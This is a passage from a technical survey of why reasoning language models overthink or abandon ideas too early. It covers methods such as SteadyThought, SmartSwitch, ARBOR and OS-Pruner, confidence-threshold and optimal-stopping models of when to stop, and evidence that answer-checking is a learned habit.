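Peng and colleagues used the promising thoughts to retrain the models. Each training pair contains a successful continuation of a thought and the model's original continuation of the same thought, and training makes the first more probable relative to the second. Across three mathematics sets and a programming set, this cut tokens by 19% to 35% and raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points, depending on the model. On AIME 2024, the four models' accuracy rose by 2.5 to 6.7 points.

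Peng and colleagues also retested Wang and colleagues' penalty on the same models. It raised average accuracy by 0.05 to 1.75 points and barely changed the token counts, but on AIME 2024 it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 62.1% to 58.3%.

SteadyThought's gains probably don't come from persistence alone. The preferred continuations were usually much shorter than the originals, and averaging the training objective over length weakens the preference for short text but doesn't remove it. The suppressed words included "check", "verify" and "again", so the training discouraged checking as well as switching. Responses were also limited to 14,336 tokens, and a model that writes less will finish more often under a limit, even if its ideas are no better. In the worked example, Qwen3-8B hit the limit without an answer before training and solved the problem in 7,413 tokens afterwards.

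Training a model to persist might also make it stick with bad ideas. Peng and colleagues tested this by starting models from first thoughts that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had judged wrong. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered in 20.3% of cases, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B in 26.6%, up from 23.5%. Training therefore didn't make either model worse at recovering from a bad start, though both still failed most of the time.

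*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) intervenes while the model is writing. Its software detects words that signal a switch and sends the preceding thought to a process reward model, a separate model trained to score steps of reasoning. If the thought scores above 0.70, the software deletes the switch, adds a sentence urging the model to explore the idea further, and lets the model continue. It does this at most three times per problem. This design avoids the main weakness of the judge test because the reward model has no access to the answer key and the original model has to finish the thought itself.

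Zhang and colleagues report that selective intervention raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 4.1 to 11.2 points across five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model went from 28.9% to 40.0%, compared with 31.3% with the switching penalty. They also tried intervening at every switch, up to the same limit of three interventions. On AIME 2025, that lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 20.0% to 18.9%, while selective intervention raised it to 36.7%. This suggests that encouragement alone does not help and that the choice of thoughts matters.

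But the gains depend on the exact threshold. These are the accuracies on AIME 2024:

| Threshold | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28.9% | 55.5% | 69.7% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| 0.68 | 30.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.69 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.70 | 40.0% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
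| 0.71 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |

At thresholds of 0.69 and 0.71, the gain vanishes or turns into a loss for every model. Five models of very different ability seem unlikely to all need the same cutoff to within 0.01. Zhang and colleagues say they report averages over 32 runs, but all 20 scores with an intervention equal a whole number of problems out of 30, which would rarely happen with such averages. The scores look like single runs, and the results at 0.70 need replication before readers can put much trust in them.

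Zhang and colleagues also measure underthinking by counting the thoughts shorter than a set length, such as 100 tokens. This count rises with problem difficulty and is higher in wrong responses. But a short thought may be a bad idea that the model was right to drop, so the count does not distinguish underthinking from a lack of understanding.

### When switching is justified

For some tasks, a program can calculate whether an abandoned idea could still have succeeded, without relying on a judge model. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) does this for logic-grid puzzles, the game of combining numbers to make 24, and planning a sequence of actions. A language model translated each step of Qwen3-8B's traces into a formal operation, and a program tracked which branches of the search could still lead to a solution.

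In half of the steps that a search for switching words flagged as underthinking, the model was abandoning a line of thought that had already failed. Penalizing those words would therefore suppress justified switches about as often as premature ones, which may partly explain why the gains from the switching penalty are small.

When the model left a hypothesis that could still have worked, it typically spent about 21% of the trace elsewhere before it came back, if it came back at all. For abandoned subgoals, the figure was 47%. Yet traces where this happened were not much more likely to end in a wrong answer than traces of the same length on the same task, with odds ratios of 1.07 for hypotheses and 1.24 for subgoals (1 means no difference). On these puzzles, leaving a good idea mostly wasted tokens, because the model usually reached the answer by another route or by returning.

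Human annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as underthinking, a much lower share than for its other categories. Also, a branch counts as alive if a program that applies the rules finds that a correct solution is still reachable from it, even if Qwen3-8B could not have found that solution.

### Right responses and wrong responses

Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues disagree partly because they chose different responses to study. The underthinking score covers only responses with a wrong final answer, so R1's score of 65.4% on the hardest MATH500 problems is based only on the 7.5% of responses it got wrong. Outcome efficiency, the measure of overthinking, counts surplus tokens only in responses that contain a correct answer.

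Suppose a model has a sound idea in its first 500 tokens, abandons it, and writes 9,500 more. If its final answer is wrong, the response's underthinking score is 0.95. If it instead finds the right answer by another route at token 9,000, the underthinking score excludes the response, and outcome efficiency counts only the last 1,000 tokens as surplus, even though the model abandoned the same idea at the same point.

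Looking only at incorrect responses may make abandoning a line of thought seem more harmful than it is. To find out whether it causes errors, researchers also need to know how often it occurs in correct responses. Li and colleagues counted it in both and found odds ratios near 1.

The two measures also overlap. Li and colleagues found that in a sixth to a third of the failing traces they examined, depending on the task, the model reached a complete correct solution and then moved on from it. Most of these traces ended in a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. This is overthinking, but Wang and colleagues' score would count it as underthinking because the final answer is wrong. Some benchmarks score both failures together, so such a trace doesn't have to be classified as one or the other.

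## Explanation one: the model stops when an answer is good enough

Suppose a model's first candidate answer is right, but the model is only 90% confident in it and needs to be 98% confident to end its trace. It will keep checking the answer until then, and a researcher with the answer key will count every check as overthinking. The best case for the acceptance-threshold explanation is that it requires no fault in the model, only a threshold higher than the model's confidence in a typical first answer.

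Psychologists have modelled quick human decisions this way for decades. In evidence accumulation models, which *Extending Evidence Accumulation Models to Bounded Continuous Self-report Data* (2026) builds on, evidence for each option grows over time until one option reaches a boundary and triggers the decision. The best-known version, the drift diffusion model of 1978, describes the accumulated evidence $X_t$ as

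$$dX_t = v\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t,$$

where $v$ is the average rate at which evidence arrives and $\sigma\,dW_t$ is random noise. The person chooses one option if $X_t$ rises to $a$ and the other if it falls to 0. The right option will usually be ahead for some time before it reaches the boundary, and an observer who knew the answer could call that time wasted.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2026) were inspired by these models, and found in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* that reasoning models gather sufficient information early in the trace. This finding is compatible with a high boundary, because a model may require more information before it stops than it needs to answer correctly.

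### A fixed bar and an optimal searcher

A small calculation shows when a fixed bar and optimal stopping give different results. Suppose a candidate answer is correct with probability 0.90. A check uses 1,000 tokens, catches half of all errors and never rejects a correct answer. The model fixes every error that a check catches. A correct answer scores 1 and each token subtracts 0.00001, so a check subtracts 0.01.

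At confidence $p$, the next check turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability $(1-p)/2$, which is the expected gain. If the check finds nothing, Bayes' rule raises the confidence to

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2}.$$

One clean check takes the model from 0.90 to 0.90/0.95, or 0.947. The table follows a model whose checks all come back clean:

| Clean checks so far | Confidence | Gain from one more check | Worth 0.01? | Worth 0.02? |
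|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.050 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.026 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.973 | 0.014 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.986 | 0.007 | No | No |

A searcher stops after three checks if it weighs the gain from each check against the penalty for making it. It only has to look one check ahead because the gains keep shrinking. A satisficer with a fixed threshold of 0.98 also stops after three. With a penalty of 0.01 per check, that threshold is optimal, because another check is worthwhile exactly when $(1-p)/2$ exceeds 0.01, which means when $p$ is below 0.98.

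If the token penalty doubles, each check lowers the reward by 0.02. Checking is then worthwhile only when confidence is below 0.96, so the optimal searcher stops after two checks, at 0.973, while the satisficer still makes three. An experimenter can change the token penalty in a training reward, so this difference is testable in principle.

The quality of the checks matters too. Suppose the model mostly repeats its own working, and each check catches only one error in twenty. The first check then gains 0.005, which is less than the original penalty of 0.01 per check, so the optimal searcher stops at once. The satisficer needs 34 clean checks to raise its confidence from 0.90 to 0.98. A fixed threshold would therefore produce long runs of near-identical checks when the checks are poor. Chen and colleagues did find that the second solution often rechecked the first by the same method.

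A fixed threshold for a good enough answer also explains why a model would stop when nothing penalizes length. Without a penalty, an optimal searcher would keep checking as long as another check might catch an error. DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero did not penalize length, yet R1-Zero still ended its traces. A limit on output length during training would also have given it a reason to finish, so this argument is suggestive at best.

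A confidence threshold has more trouble explaining the effect of problem difficulty. A model that starts with a confidence of 0.50 needs six clean checks to pass 0.98, and one that starts at 0.98 needs none, so harder problems should get more checks. But Chen and colleagues found slightly more solutions on easier problems. If QwQ wrote thirteen solutions to 2 plus 3 because it was not yet confident enough, then either its confidence in 5 was strangely low or its threshold was very close to 1.

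### Confidence in real traces

A threshold can only work if the model's confidence carries information about its answer. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, using 480 traces that Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B wrote for the AIME 2024 problems. Before every "Wait", they forced an answer and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the answer's tokens. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, give a confidence of about 0.85. Answers with higher confidence were more often right and more often matched the model's final answer.

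But high confidence did not make the model stop. After its confidence first reached 0.95, Nemotron wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens, and many traces ran on for more than 10,000.

That rules out a bar at 0.95 on this measure, though not a higher one. In the worked example, a model at 0.947 is still two checks, or 2,000 tokens, short of its bar. A higher bar would make sense, because Min and colleagues' confidence rule often stopped on wrong answers at 0.95. Confidence can also drop after its first peak. Continuations of 10,000 tokens are harder to explain in any of these ways, unless the checks provided almost no evidence.

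Hosseini and colleagues then trained models to predict their own confidence. At points along a model's own traces, they appended a sentence about how confident it was in the answer so far and trained it to fill in the percentage, which they calculated from the model's token probabilities. The training loss was computed only on that percentage. The training did not reward short traces or show the model where to stop, and the model generated text as usual afterwards. Across four model families, average token use fell by 10% to 19%, while average accuracy changed by at most about one point.

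If a model stops when it reaches a confidence threshold, one that had been underestimating its confidence would now stop sooner. A control suggests that the content of the labels mattered. The correct percentages cut token use by 11.7% for Gemma-4-E2B and 9.7% for Nemotron. When Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the percentages between examples, token use fell by 0.1% for Gemma-4-E2B and rose by 4.0% for Nemotron.

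Other controls fit this explanation less well. If a model stops when it judges its answer to be right, training it on whether the answer was actually right should shorten responses at least as much as training it on the confidence labels. Instead, training on correctness lengthened Gemma's responses by 5.9% and shortened Nemotron's by only 2.9%. Training only on position in the trace shortened Gemma's responses by 7.3%, more than half the effect of the confidence labels, but had no effect on Nemotron's.

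The mix of sentences in the shortened traces also fits poorly with a threshold. Hosseini and colleagues sorted the sentences into categories such as planning, exploring and verifying, and found that confidence training barely changed the share of each. If the model had simply reached its threshold sooner, it should have cut mostly the checks after its answer, which would have lowered the share of verification.

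### When a fixed bar does badly

A stopping rule with a fixed threshold depends only on how good the current answer is. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) proved in *OS-Pruner* that such a rule can do worse than optimal stopping by an arbitrarily large factor, even if it uses the exact probability that the current answer is right.

They consider software that can end a model's thinking after any paragraph and force an answer. Stopping earns

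$$r = A - \lambda L,$$

where $A$ is the probability that the forced answer is right, $L$ is the number of tokens so far and $\lambda$ is the token price. The best rule weighs this against the expected reward from going on. A fixed-bar rule stops when $A$ reaches some number $\gamma$, whatever lies ahead.

Their proof needs only two states, a promising one and a hopeless one, which are equally likely. In both of them the model has written nothing so far and its current answer is right with the same small probability $\varepsilon$. From the promising state, one more token produces a certainly correct answer, so continuing earns $1-\lambda$. From the hopeless state, the model writes $M$ more tokens and ends up certainly wrong, which earns $-\lambda M$. The best rule continues in the promising state, stops in the hopeless one, and earns on average

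$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon.$$

A fixed bar cannot separate the states, because $A$ is $\varepsilon$ in both. If it stops in both, it earns $\varepsilon$. If it continues in both, it earns $(1-\lambda-\lambda M)/2$, and a large enough $M$ pushes this below $\varepsilon$. The best fixed bar therefore earns $\varepsilon$, and the ratio between the two rules is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{2\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

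which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $M = 9$, the best rule earns 0.455 and the best fixed bar earns 0.01.

A penalty of 0.1 per token is unrealistically high, though. The worked example uses 0.00001, which is also one of the penalties Ehab and colleagues used to train their software. At that penalty, a fixed bar does better by stopping in both states only if the hopeless branch runs longer than about 98,000 tokens. With a branch of 15,000 tokens, the limit in their experiments, the fixed bar does best by continuing in both states. It earns 0.425, while the best rule earns 0.505.

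The gap also depends on the current answer being almost certainly wrong. If that answer were right with probability 0.9 in both states, always stopping would score 0.9, and no rule can score more than 1. So a fixed bar loses little when the model already has an answer that is probably correct, as in overthinking. It can lose much more when the model has only a half-finished idea.

Ehab and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule in practice. They trained a small add-on to maximize the reward above, and trained a second one, with the same design, to predict whether the current answer was right and to stop at a fixed bar. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1, with the tokens per response in brackets:

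| Test set | Full trace | Fixed bar on correctness | Optimal-stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.7% (1,219) | 87.5% (724) | 88.0% (496) |
| MATH500 | 77.4% (3,377) | 76.9% (2,247) | 78.1% (1,325) |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 48.0% (9,873) | 47.9% (9,846) | 47.1% (9,190) |

The optimal-stopping rule saved considerably more tokens on the two easier sets at similar accuracy. The text of *OS-Pruner* gives the MATH500 saving as 52.8%, but these figures imply 61%. With gpt-oss-20b, the advantage almost disappeared. The rule averaged 82.7% accuracy at 2,189 tokens, and FlashThink, which uses another language model to judge whether the reasoning is sufficient and stops at a fixed threshold, averaged 82.9% at 2,181.

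All of this concerns external software that monitors a model, so it cannot establish which stopping rule, if any, the model itself follows. One test it suggests is whether a model continues from promising states and stops in hopeless ones when its current answer is equally good in both. If so, the model is not using a fixed correctness threshold.

### Matching a stated answer

If checks raise the model's confidence towards a stopping threshold, the end-of-thinking token should presumably become more likely as they succeed. *ThinkBrake* (2025) relies on a related premise, that the gap between the end-of-thinking token and the most likely alternative narrows as useful reasoning runs out.

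One researcher's 2026 post on the forum LessWrong describes a very different pattern. It has not been peer reviewed, and most of it concerns one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. The researcher forced the model to answer at many points in its trace and looked for the earliest point from which the answer was right and stayed right. The median was about 30% of the way through the trace, although the post's summary puts it at about halfway. After that point, the end-of-thinking token remained very unlikely until the model wrote out its final answer, when the token's score jumped in a single step.

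Most of the jump came from a few of the network's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token position separately. One block, in layer 27 of 28, contributed about 40% of the end-of-thinking token's logit. Disabling the four most important blocks left the model unable to stop, but its text stayed coherent. The researcher called this group the termination circuit.

To find out what the circuit responds to, the researcher spliced sentences into the middle of traces and recorded how often the end-of-thinking token became the most likely next token:

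| Spliced text | Model would stop |
|---|---|
| Its own final answer, after the answer had settled | 94% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| Its own final answer, before the answer had settled | 16% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| Random text with no answer | 0% |

These figures suggest that the model stops when the trace states an answer that matches the one the model has already worked out. On this account, overthinking happens because nothing pushes the model to state its answer early. The researcher also tried to trigger stopping by shifting the model's internal state in a single direction, which should work if one rising quantity controlled the decision. The best direction produced only about 20% of the effect of copying in the whole state from the real stopping point.

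The splicing results are weaker evidence against a threshold than they look. A model with a confidence threshold would also not stop on a different number, because its confidence in that number would be low, and it would be less likely to stop before it had worked out the answer. The model's tendency to stop stays flat between settling on an answer and stating it, which is stronger evidence, because that tendency should have risen if confidence were climbing towards a threshold. A threshold might still operate one step earlier by determining when the model writes out its answer, which the experiments don't explain.

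*Concise-9B* (2026) reports measurements of a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, that fit the idea that models state their answers late. When the model was forced to answer partway through its thinking, its answer had settled on the final one within the first 36% of the thinking in half of all traces. The model often hadn't yet written that answer down as its conclusion. Only 30% to 61% of traces, depending on the test, had an explicit statement such as "the answer is" before the end, after which the stated answer no longer changed. Only 5% to 11% of the thinking tokens came after that statement. Wrong answers also settled early.

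This explanation doesn't fit QwQ's thirteen solutions to 2 plus 3, because a model that stops once it has written an answer matching its own would have stopped after the first. The circuit may respond only to sentences worded as a final answer, or it may work differently in QwQ. The researcher reports finding the same mechanism in Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small-24B but did not test QwQ.

### An early guess that conflicts with the reasoning

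A model might also stay below its bar because something counts against its answer. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The First Impression Problem* that a reasoning model forms a guess as soon as it reads the question, and that it reflects for longer when its reasoning contradicts the guess. In one of their examples, R1 counts the letter r in "strawberry". It immediately guesses 2, but its reasoning gives 3, and it keeps checking.

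To measure the model's initial guess, Dang and colleagues ended the thinking section before any reasoning and sampled 64 immediate answers to each question. They compared these with the answer the model gave after normal reasoning, using the average distance for numbers and the share of guesses that differed for multiple-choice questions. They then split the questions into a half with guesses closer to the final answer and a half with guesses further away. In CharCount, the model counts how many times a letter occurs in a word, here with prompts in Chinese, and KnowLogic consists of multiple-choice logic questions.

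| Test set | Model | Accuracy of guess | Tokens, closer half | Tokens, further half | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharCount | R1 | 55.8% | 557 | 736 | 32.1% |
| CharCount | QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 716 | 866 | 21.0% |
| KnowLogic | R1 | 29.4% | 2,966 | 4,214 | 42.1% |
| KnowLogic | QwQ-32B | 29.7% | 5,695 | 7,167 | 25.9% |
| AIME 2024 | R1 | 3.3% | 7,935 | 9,764 | 23.6% |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B | 0.0% | 10,240 | 13,522 | 32.1% |

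The questions with distant guesses may be harder, and for numerical answers the distance tends to grow with the size of the answer. Dang and colleagues respond that traces in every group were almost the same length up to the first answer, so the extra tokens came afterwards. That makes difficulty a less likely cause, although a question can be easy to answer but hard to verify.

Their interventions on the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 are better evidence. They fine-tuned the model on 50 rephrasings of a statement about a particular CharCount question, then tested it on that question. Where the model's original guess had been good, it reasoned for an average of 455 tokens after training on false statements about the question, compared with 356 after training on unrelated false statements. Where the guess had been bad, it averaged 412 tokens after training on true statements about the question,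 compared with 601 after training on unrelated true ones. Planting a guess therefore changed how long the model reasoned, at least on letter counting.

In another intervention, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model produced its first answer. This cut the text after that answer by 31% to 54% across five test sets, and accuracy held up or improved on the harder ones. On AIME 2024, the average length fell from 10,796 tokens to 7,706, while accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. They conclude that rereading the question revives the guess. They also found that the model's attention to the question rose more than fourfold when it was about to reflect. But a model that cannot see the question also cannot check whether it misread it, and might reflect less for that reason alone.

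The threshold view can explain much of this, because a conflicting guess is evidence against the answer and should lower the model's confidence. The more accurate the guesses are, the more it should fall. Suppose the model's reasoning is right with probability 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, and its guesses are right with probability $g$, independently of the reasoning. A wrong answer will almost always differ from the guess, and a right answer will differ with probability $1-g$, so a conflict lowers the odds to about $9(1-g)$ to 1.

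R1's guesses on CharCount are right 55.8% of the time. At that accuracy, confidence falls to 0.80, and the model in the worked example would need four clean checks instead of three. On AIME 2024 the guesses are right 3.3% of the time, so confidence falls only to 0.897 and three checks are still enough. A model that weighted its guesses properly would therefore hardly react to them on AIME, but traces there grew by 24% for R1 and 32% for QwQ, about as much as on CharCount. This calculation ignores any information that a wrong guess close to the answer may carry. If the models stop when their confidence reaches a bar, that confidence gives far too much weight to a bad first guess.

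The same pressure can keep a model from finishing. The distilled model sometimes repeated identical text without giving a final answer, which Dang and colleagues call parroting. It did so in 6.6% of the CharCount cases where the last number it wrote was far from its guesses and in 2.8% of the others. A model that could never become confident enough to stop would behave this way, but repetition can have other causes, and the comparison shows only a correlation.

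### Dropping a line of thought

The threshold view can explain underthinking only if it also includes a lower threshold. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses an upper and a lower threshold in software that monitors a model's confidence from outside. Its examples show Qwen3-8B working on two AIME questions. On one, confidence climbs steadily until it crosses the upper threshold, and the software ends the trace. On the other, which the model cannot solve, confidence fluctuates without reaching the upper threshold, and the software uses the lower threshold to end the trace and save tokens.

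A model might apply a similar rule to each line of thought and move on when its confidence in the current one falls too low. Early in a hard problem, even a sound idea gives the model little confidence in any particular answer, because most of the work is still to come. Ehab and colleagues' proof calls this the promising state, where the current answer is almost certainly wrong but continuing is still the right choice. A rule based on current confidence would therefore drop good ideas along with bad ones, and more often on harder problems. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that models produce more thoughts on harder problems.

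Whether a switch is a mistake also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a model abandons any line of thought with less than a 40% chance of success, and its current line has a 30% chance. Switching is a mistake if a fresh start has only a 10% chance, but sensible if it has a 50% chance. An optimal searcher would compare these options. A model with a fixed threshold wouldn't, so it would make both premature and justified switches, roughly the mixture that Li and colleagues found in their puzzles.

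Early guesses could add to the switching. Dang and colleagues found that words marking reflection became much more frequent when the guess was further from the reasoned answer, which they attribute to the model switching between thoughts. On AIME 2024, the immediate guesses of all three of their models were almost always wrong, so a correct line of thought would nearly always contradict the guess. This may partly explain why the models Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues tested questioned or discarded complete reference solutions to problems from the same set.

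This explanation has trouble accounting for both behaviours in the same model. QwQ would need an extremely high bar to write thirteen solutions to 2 plus 3, but a high bar should have prevented its unsupported guess on the ellipse problem. A bar that drops as the trace gets longer could produce both results, but it would no longer be a fixed level of confidence. Without an independent way to measure the bar at each point, a researcher could fit it to almost any trace.

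## Explanation two: checking is a learned habit

A language model continues a text the way similar texts continued in its training. Many reasoning models learn from traces that other models wrote, and the rest learn from their own. In these traces, a sentence like "so the total is 3" often comes just before "wait, let me make sure". A model that has learned this pattern will check its answer because a check usually comes next, whether the answer is right or wrong, and even when it is obvious. It doesn't need to estimate its confidence or apply a threshold to do this.

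If QwQ has learned to follow every stretch of work with a check or a new approach, that would explain both of its odd responses, which a fixed threshold could not. On 2 plus 3, every stretch ends in an answer, so QwQ would keep solving a problem it has already solved. On the ellipse problem, the first stretch ends without an answer, and the same habit would lead QwQ to drop a good idea.

### How R1 returns to its first answer

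Marjanović and colleagues describe R1's response to a grade-school problem that asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 worked out the answer, 3, in its first pass. It then went back three times to reconsider what "half that much" meant, got 3 each time, and only then wrote that it was confident. The researchers call this rumination, after the way cows chew their food again.

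They had GPT-4o label the stages of 400 traces from four kinds of task, then inspected the labels themselves. R1's restatement of the problem and its closing decision each stayed about the same length across tasks, and the main difference was how much R1 wrote when going back over its first solution. On mathematics problems, the first pass was usually the longest, and later passes got shorter, with a longer one roughly every five passes. That interval is only approximate, because the long passes came at different points in different traces.

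The longer passes usually tried a new approach, while the short ones mostly repeated old checks or abandoned a new idea. In one MATH500 trace, R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people around a table with three of them together. It found the right answer, 720, in its first pass, but later got 240 by another method. This conflict led to more checking, in which R1 went back and forth between the two answers and by the twentieth pass had reached 480.

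R1 also kept re-examining points it had just described as settled. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that its statements of confidence do not show that it is monitoring its own progress. This fits a habit better than a threshold. But rumination varied with the problem. R1 repeated more five-word sequences and used a less varied vocabulary on harder mathematics problems. Some of the extra repetition may come from length alone, since longer texts on one subject repeat more phrases.

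### Most checks confirm the earlier answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reflection changes an answer. They tested eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, four trained by reinforcement learning and four by distillation. The problems came from AIME 2024 and 2025, the easier AMC competition, OlympiadBench and MATH500. Each model wrote 3,427 traces, more than half of them from 32 attempts at each AIME problem.

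Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, marked every line that stated a candidate answer. Human annotators accepted 94% of the 426 candidates in a sample of 100 traces. Kang and colleagues then sorted the steps from one candidate to the next into five types: right to right, wrong to the same wrong answer, wrong to right, wrong to a different wrong answer, and right to wrong.

Over 90% of the steps confirmed the earlier answer, meaning that they went from right to right or repeated the same wrong answer. Corrections from wrong to right mostly made up less than 2%. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. (The average token counts in the paper's appendix imply a slightly lower range, 15% to 41%.)

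Corrections are rare partly because most first answers are already right. Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 81.2% of the time and its final answers 84.7%, so reflection removed almost a fifth of its errors. On MATH500, reflection removed two-thirds of them, raising accuracy from 92.2% to 97.4%. Averaged over the eight models, reflection added 3.8 points on MATH500 but only 0.6 on AIME 2024. Some of the MATH500 gain may come from formatting, because answers there can be expressions and the grading program may reject a first version that is mathematically right.

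The token counts show how strongly each model's checking depends on the problem. In this table, the first number in each cell is for MATH500 and the second for the much harder AIME 2025:

| Model | Tokens to first candidate | Tokens of reflection | Candidates per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 3,547 / 14,272 | 5,936 / 6,410 | 9.3 / 4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2,522 / 12,254 | 2,345 / 3,705 | 6.9 / 3.7 |
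| R1 (May 2025 version) | 2,241 / 11,823 | 2,194 / 3,558 | 6.3 / 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,339 / 9,085 | 444 / 991 | 2.5 / 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,039 / 5,861 | 386 / 1,242 | 3.0 / 3.1 |

Magistral-Small's checking comes closest to a pure habit. It used four times as many tokens to reach a first answer on AIME 2025 as on MATH500, but its reflection was only 8% longer. Across all five test sets, its reflection stayed between 5,936 and 6,830 tokens. By contrast, gpt-oss-20b's reflection more than tripled from MATH500 to AIME 2025.

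Six of the eight models stated more candidate answers on MATH500 than on either AIME set, so Kang and colleagues conclude that models reflect more on easier problems. Measured by length, however, models reflect more on harder problems, since every model wrote more text after its first answer on AIME than on MATH500.

### Why training keeps the habit

Kang and colleagues' second experiment suggests why training doesn't remove checks, even though they rarely change the answer. They collected traces by R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended correctly and stated the right answer more than six times. They cut each trace at each of its first six candidate answers, added the end-of-thinking token, and had the original model write the reply. This gave six training sets, each reduced to 28 million tokens. The set cut at the first answer had 6,754 problems, and the set cut at the sixth had 3,405, because its traces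 were about twice as long.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each set. With Qwen3-8B's traces, average accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the six-answer set than after training on the one-answer set. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for 0.3. The models took about as many tokens as before to reach a first answer but wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response. With R1's traces, the difference was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from first answers and 1.15 from reflection.

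The model trained on text with more checking therefore checked more, as the habit explanation predicts. This also suggests why the habit survives. A developer comparing the two models will keep the one that checks more because it is more accurate, even though it gains most of its advantage before it starts checking. Kang and colleagues suspect that traces with more reflection teach better first answers by showing several ways to solve the same problem, but they did not test this directly.

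One experiment tested whether examples of successful correction teach a model to correct itself. It used about 6,000 problems, each with one trace that corrected a wrong answer and another whose candidate answers were all right, and mixed the two kinds of trace in five proportions. After a wrong candidate, the fine-tuned Llama model's next candidate was right 5.0% to 5.9% of the time, with no trend across the mixtures. Training on traces taught the models to check their answers, but training on successful corrections did not make them better at correcting wrong ones.

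Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after it. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. A reward for the final answer gives every token in a trace the same weight, so it reinforces unnecessary checks along with the reasoning that led to the answer.

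The checks appear to have some value, since removing them lowered accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to end Qwen3-8B's thinking at the first one. Token use fell by 29.9%, and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then added a second small model that used only the question to choose whether to stop at the first candidate or the third. This version used 24.5% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Detector errors may explain part of the loss. On AIME 2025, stopping at the first detected answer lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, twice what reflection had added there, so the detector probably ended some traces before they reached a real answer.

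### One "wait" makes another more likely

Each check might also make the next more likely. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They took 100 responses that did not contain the word "wait" and inserted it once. Over the next 20 positions, the model's probability of writing "wait" was about 100 times higher than before. The inserted word didn't point to any error, so the text alone was enough to prompt more checking. But the probability may still have been small if it was tiny to begin with.

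They also report that the model gave "wait" an average probability of 0.88 where it wrote the word, which they call overconfidence. That figure comes from the 100 responses with the most uses of "wait", and the words a model writes tend to be ones that had a high probability, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would write "wait" in general.

Ding and colleagues made "wait", "hmm", "but", "alternatively" and similar words almost impossible for the model to produce. Across six mathematics test sets, the average response shrank by 30.6%, from 6,105 to 4,234 tokens, while accuracy barely changed, from 43.9% to 44.0%. This suggests that many of the checks were unnecessary. However, responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, and the unmodified model averaged 7,410 on AIME 2024, so many of its responses there were probably cut off. Shorter responses would score better for that reason alone.

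In their error analysis, too much reflection or running out of room caused 86% of the model's failures before the change and 37% after it. Overall accuracy hardly moved, so other kinds of failure must have become more common. Some of these may be mistakes that the missing checks would have caught, and others may have been hidden before because the response never finished.

Ding and colleagues suggest another reason why training doesn't remove the habit. Reinforcement learning compares several responses to the same question, and if nearly all of them contain these words, there is no short alternative to reward. They therefore had the model write half of its training responses with the words blocked, and gave extra weight to correct ones from that half. After 80 training steps, accuracy rose by 4.0 points and average length fell by 15.4%, compared with 2.7 points and 6.2% after 90 steps of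 ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The parts of a model that check an answer

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that do the checking. They used R1-Zero's recipe to train Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained model's traces have a very regular form. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it tried four combinations and marked each "not 28". It marked the fifth, 40 × 14 / 20, "this works" and ended the trace.

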